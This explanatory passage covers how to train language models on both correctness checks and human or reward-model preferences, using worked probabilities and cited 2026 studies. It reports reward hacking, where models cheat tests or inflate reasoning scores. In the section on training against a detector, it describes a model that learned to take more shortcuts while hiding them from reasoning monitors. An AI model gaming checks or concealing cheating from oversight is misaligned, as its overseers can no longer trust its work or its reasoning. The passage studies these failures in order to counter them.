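The checker is right and the rater wrong in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of all cases. The checker is wrong and the rater right in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. So when they disagree, the checker is right 36 times out of 42, or 86% of the time. In general, if the checker's accuracy is c and the rater's is r:

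`P(checker right when they disagree) = c(1 − r) / (c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r)`

Suppose raters see a reference, such as a description of the known bug, and this raises their accuracy to 85%. The checker is then right in only 61% of disagreements. If three such raters vote and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time and becomes a better guide than the checker.

| Who disagrees with the checker | Their accuracy | How often they disagree | Checker right when they disagree |
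|---|---|---|---|
| One rater without help | 60% | 42% | 86% |
| One rater with a reference | 85% | 22% | 61% |
| Majority of three raters with a reference | 94% | 15% | 37% |

The example assumes that each assistant was equally likely to have caught the error. If B catches it in 80% of such cases, then when the checker votes for A and an unaided rater picks B, the checker is right only 60% of the time.

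It also assumes that the checker and the rater make mistakes independently, although both can miss a well-hidden bug. Shared mistakes don't change which one to believe, since the more accurate of the two is still right in most disagreements, but they do make agreement less reliable. With unaided raters and independent mistakes, both are wrong in 7% of the cases where they agree. That rises to 14% if the raters also miss everything the checker misses.

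A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between kinds of question. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained language models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any code. Their best model overall picked correctly 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs failed at least half of their tests, but only 66.8% of the time when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of them. Guessing would give about 32%.

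Choosing from a longer list is a different task from choosing between two reviews, but a similar drop could occur with two reviews. If the checker in the example were right only 67% of the time on subtle bugs, it would be right in 26% of its disagreements with a rater who had a reference. The developer should then trust the checker on obvious bugs and the raters on subtle ones, provided the raters are still right 85% of the time on subtle bugs.

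### Correctness first, or a weighted sum?

Developers can also use both signals in the same training run. Suppose a model writes four programs for the same request. A test shows whether each one works, and a reward model gives each a preference score from 0 to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Program | Passes the test | Preference score | Sum with 30% weight on the test | Sum with 80% weight on the test | Test × preference | Rank with correctness first |
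|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Yes | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 1 |
| X | Yes | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Y | No | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0 | 3 |
| Z | No | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 | 4 |

With 30% of the weight on the test, the attractive but broken program Y scores higher than the working program X. A correctness gate prevents this by ranking every program that passes above every program that fails, and using preference only to order the programs within each group. Multiplying the two scores also acts as a gate, but it gives all failing programs zero, so the model can't learn that some failures are closer to working than others.

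In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on mathematics. Their model wrote eight answers to each question. A check marked each answer right or wrong, and a second model scored the answer's reasoning steps. G3PO ranks the answers by correctness, then by reasoning score, and converts the ranks into evenly spaced training weights from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

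| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.0% |
| Reasoning score only | 36.4% |
| Check only | 37.4% |
| Sum with 20% weight on the check | 36.0% |
| Sum with equal weights | 37.5% |
| Sum with 80% weight on the check | 39.5% |
| Correctness first (G3PO) | 42.1% |

Pronesti and colleagues conclude that G3PO does better because it gives correctness strict priority. Strict priority can't fully explain G3PO's lead over the sum with 80% weight on the check. They calculate that any weight above 50% already ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, as long as the reasoning scores lie between 0 and 1. The evenly spaced weights may have helped, or the remaining 2.6 points may be partly chance, since each mathematics result comes from a single training run.

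A gate doesn't stop a model from exploiting the second score. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the average reasoning score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 under G3PO and the answers became almost twice as long, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. With an equally weighted sum, the reasoning score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. A model can exploit the reasoning score under a gate when, for example, all eight answers pass or all fail, because that score alone then determines which answers the model learns from.

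Checking more of a model's reasoning can help as much as adding a second score. In a medical task, models judged whether clinical trials had flaws that could bias their results. G3PO, which adds a second score to the check, averaged 59.5%, compared with 57.7% for the check alone. An earlier method that checked each reasoning step reached 60.8%, but many tasks have no steps that a program can check.

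*VeriGate* (2026) also found that a gate worked better than adding a check and a reasoning score at a fixed weight.

The second signal can also protect the check from cheating. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the result of a check by a score for how closely a solution resembles human work. On one coding task, models easily learned to cheat the check, but the second score readily detected the cheating. When the researchers added the two scores, a cheating solution could still earn a reward, but multiplying them reduced its reward to zero once the second score detected it. However, multiplying may also give a correct but unusual solution very little reward.

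None of these experiments used people's votes as the second signal. They show how to combine a reliable score with a less reliable one, but human preferences may be easier or harder to exploit than the scores they used.

### When the check is unreliable

A gate depends on an accurate check. If the check wrongly fails a correct answer, G3PO ranks that answer below every answer that passed, however good its reasoning. With a weighted sum, the second score could partly offset the failed check.

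Tao and colleagues tested a softer gate called HERO, which gives answers a reward close to 1 if they pass the check and close to 0 if they fail. A reward model adds small differences within each group. The researchers trained the same model on problems that were easy or hard to check, then measured its accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers.

| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
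|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 55.1% |
| Check only | 58.3% | 47.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 56.8% |

The check alone was the better single signal on easy-to-check problems, but on hard-to-check problems, training on it left the model slightly worse than before. One reason is that this kind of training learns from differences between answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if a strict check fails every answer. Training a second, weaker model on the check alone raised its accuracy from 33.3% to 34.6%, but HERO raised it to 41.0%.

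Most of HERO's benefit came from distinguishing between answers marked as failures, which raised accuracy from 62.2% to 68.4% on one set of hard-to-check problems. This makes sense if some of those answers were correct but in an unexpected form, because the reward model could still score them higher than wrong answers.

Keeping these differences small worked best when the check was reliable, but when many training problems were hard to check, the model did better with larger differences, which gave the reward model more influence. A developer can therefore set that influence for each kind of problem based on the check's measured error rate. Increasing the reward model's size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy slightly on the easy-to-check benchmarks and lowered it slightly on the hard-to-check set.

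### Improving the ratings

Where no program can check the answer, developers can try to make the ratings more accurate, for example by giving raters a reference or a critique. In the CriticGPT study, critics trained on ratings of code with known bugs found far more bugs than critics trained on ratings of ordinary code. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, critiques helped people find flaws in more summaries.

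This method still uses people's judgement for everything the reference doesn't cover. But it can fail if the reference is wrong, because every rater may then make the same mistake. A developer can test for this problem by giving some raters a reference with a deliberate error and counting how many follow the error.

Expert rubrics go further by replacing the overall vote with a list of scored criteria. For the question about a baby's fever, a rubric might give ten points for saying when the baby needs emergency care, three for advice on fluids and two for plain language, and take away ten for recommending an unsafe medicine. Experts write the list once, and a person or a language model can then use it to mark thousands of answers.

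A good rubric heavily penalizes a missing warning, even if the answer is well written. But the assistant earns nothing for a warning the experts forgot to list. It may also learn to mention every listed point whether or not it applies, so a rubric needs penalties for irrelevant advice. Pronesti and colleagues report that G3PO's gains carried over to open-ended medical questions graded with rubrics, but a single language model did the grading, so the result doesn't show whether clinicians would find the answers safer.

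### Reversing votes for unsafe answers

Elhassan and colleagues reversed clinicians' votes that contradicted the clinicians' own safety scores, but only to produce a new ranking of models. The same idea can be used in training. *Suan* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so the model learns to favour the safe one. *BSO* (2026) makes the same swap and drops any pair in which both answers are unsafe, since neither is a good example to learn from.

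Swapping is simple and keeps the original vote whenever both answers are safe. But it relies on accurate labels, and mistakes matter most when raters rarely prefer unsafe answers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs. Raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one in 40 of them, and both answers are safe in the other 960. A safety checker flags 90% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones. If its mistakes are independent, it will correctly swap about 34 pairs and wrongly swap about 46.

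The wrong swaps train the model to prefer the less helpful answer, and perhaps to avoid whatever triggers false alarms, such as any mention of drug doses. They don't train it to be unsafe, because both answers in those pairs are safe. Experts can prevent most of the wrong swaps by reviewing the roughly 80 pairs before the developer swaps them, which is far less work than reviewing all 1,000.

Swapping also changes nothing when both answers have the same safety label, so raters still choose between two acceptable answers by taste. Developers often want this, but a label with only two values can hide the difference between a perfectly safe answer and one that barely passes.

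### One grader for training and another for users

A checker that is good for training may be a poor product, as Trębacz and colleagues on OpenAI's Codex team argue in their account of automated code review. During training, they try to catch as many errors as possible and accept more false alarms, which waste some learning but don't interrupt anyone's work. The training checker can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer intended.

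A reviewer in everyday use has to work with incomplete instructions and unfamiliar conventions, and each false alarm wastes a person's time and reduces their trust. The team therefore warns that a single checker used for both everyday review and training could fail at both. If the coding model learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker, its code may become overly cautious or stylised, which would make later review harder.

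The harm from an over-sensitive training checker depends on whether its false alarms have a pattern. Suppose the checker fails every wrong program and, at random, half of the correct ones. Correct programs still earn more on average, so training goes in the right direction, only more slowly. But if the checker fails every correct program that uses a particular technique, the model learns to avoid that technique. The false alarms from Tao and colleagues' strict check probably had a pattern, since the check depended on the form of the answer.

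Trębacz and colleagues' results also give a reason to test a checker used in training on model-written code. Their reviewer found more of the known problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and when the researchers cut the reviewer's computing budget, its recall fell faster on Codex's code. In training, all the code comes from a model, so a test on human-written code could overstate how well the checker will do.

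### Training on what a detector can see

Training can teach a model to hide a fault instead of avoiding it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which training acted directly on this reasoning.

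Over the course of training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. Anyone who monitored only those words would have thought the model was cheating less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 80 of those, down from 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11.

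In a comparable run where training didn't take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning cheating in the other run. However, this was one small run, and part of the evidence comes from features associated with cheating rather than confirmed cases.

If a developer rewards an assistant for having no errors that a detector can find, the assistant may learn to make errors that the detector misses. The developer therefore needs a second detector that plays no part in training. If the training detector finds steadily fewer errors while the second one doesn't, the assistant is probably learning to avoid detection. The second detector should work differently, for example by having experts examine a random sample of answers, because two similar detectors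 may miss the same errors.

### Choosing a signal for the job

To choose a signal, a developer needs to know how much harm a missed error would do, whether a program or an answer key can check the answer, and whether the available raters can judge it. The developer can measure the last two with at least a hundred items that contain known errors and a similar number without errors. In the table below, raters count as skilled if they spot such errors about as well as the best available checker or, where there is no checker, much better than chance. The recommendations follow from the evidence above, but nobody has tested the table as a whole.

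| Cost of a missed error | Checkable? | Skilled raters? | What to train on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | A correctness gate, with preference among the answers that pass | Payment software rated by experienced programmers |
| High | Yes | No | A correctness gate, with votes used only for clarity and tone | Drug doses explained to patients |
| High | No | Yes | Expert rubrics, and ratings by experts who have references | Advice on unusual symptoms |
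| High | No | No | Neither signal until experts have written references or rubrics | Legal advice rated by the public |
| Low | Yes | Yes | A gate, or a weighted sum if the check often fails correct answers | Small scripts for a programmer's own use |
| Low | Yes | No | A verifiable reward, with a small weight on preference | Arithmetic practice |
| Low | No | Yes | Preference ratings | Short stories rated by editors |
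| Low | No | No | Preference ratings, with light training and a correction for length | Casual conversation |
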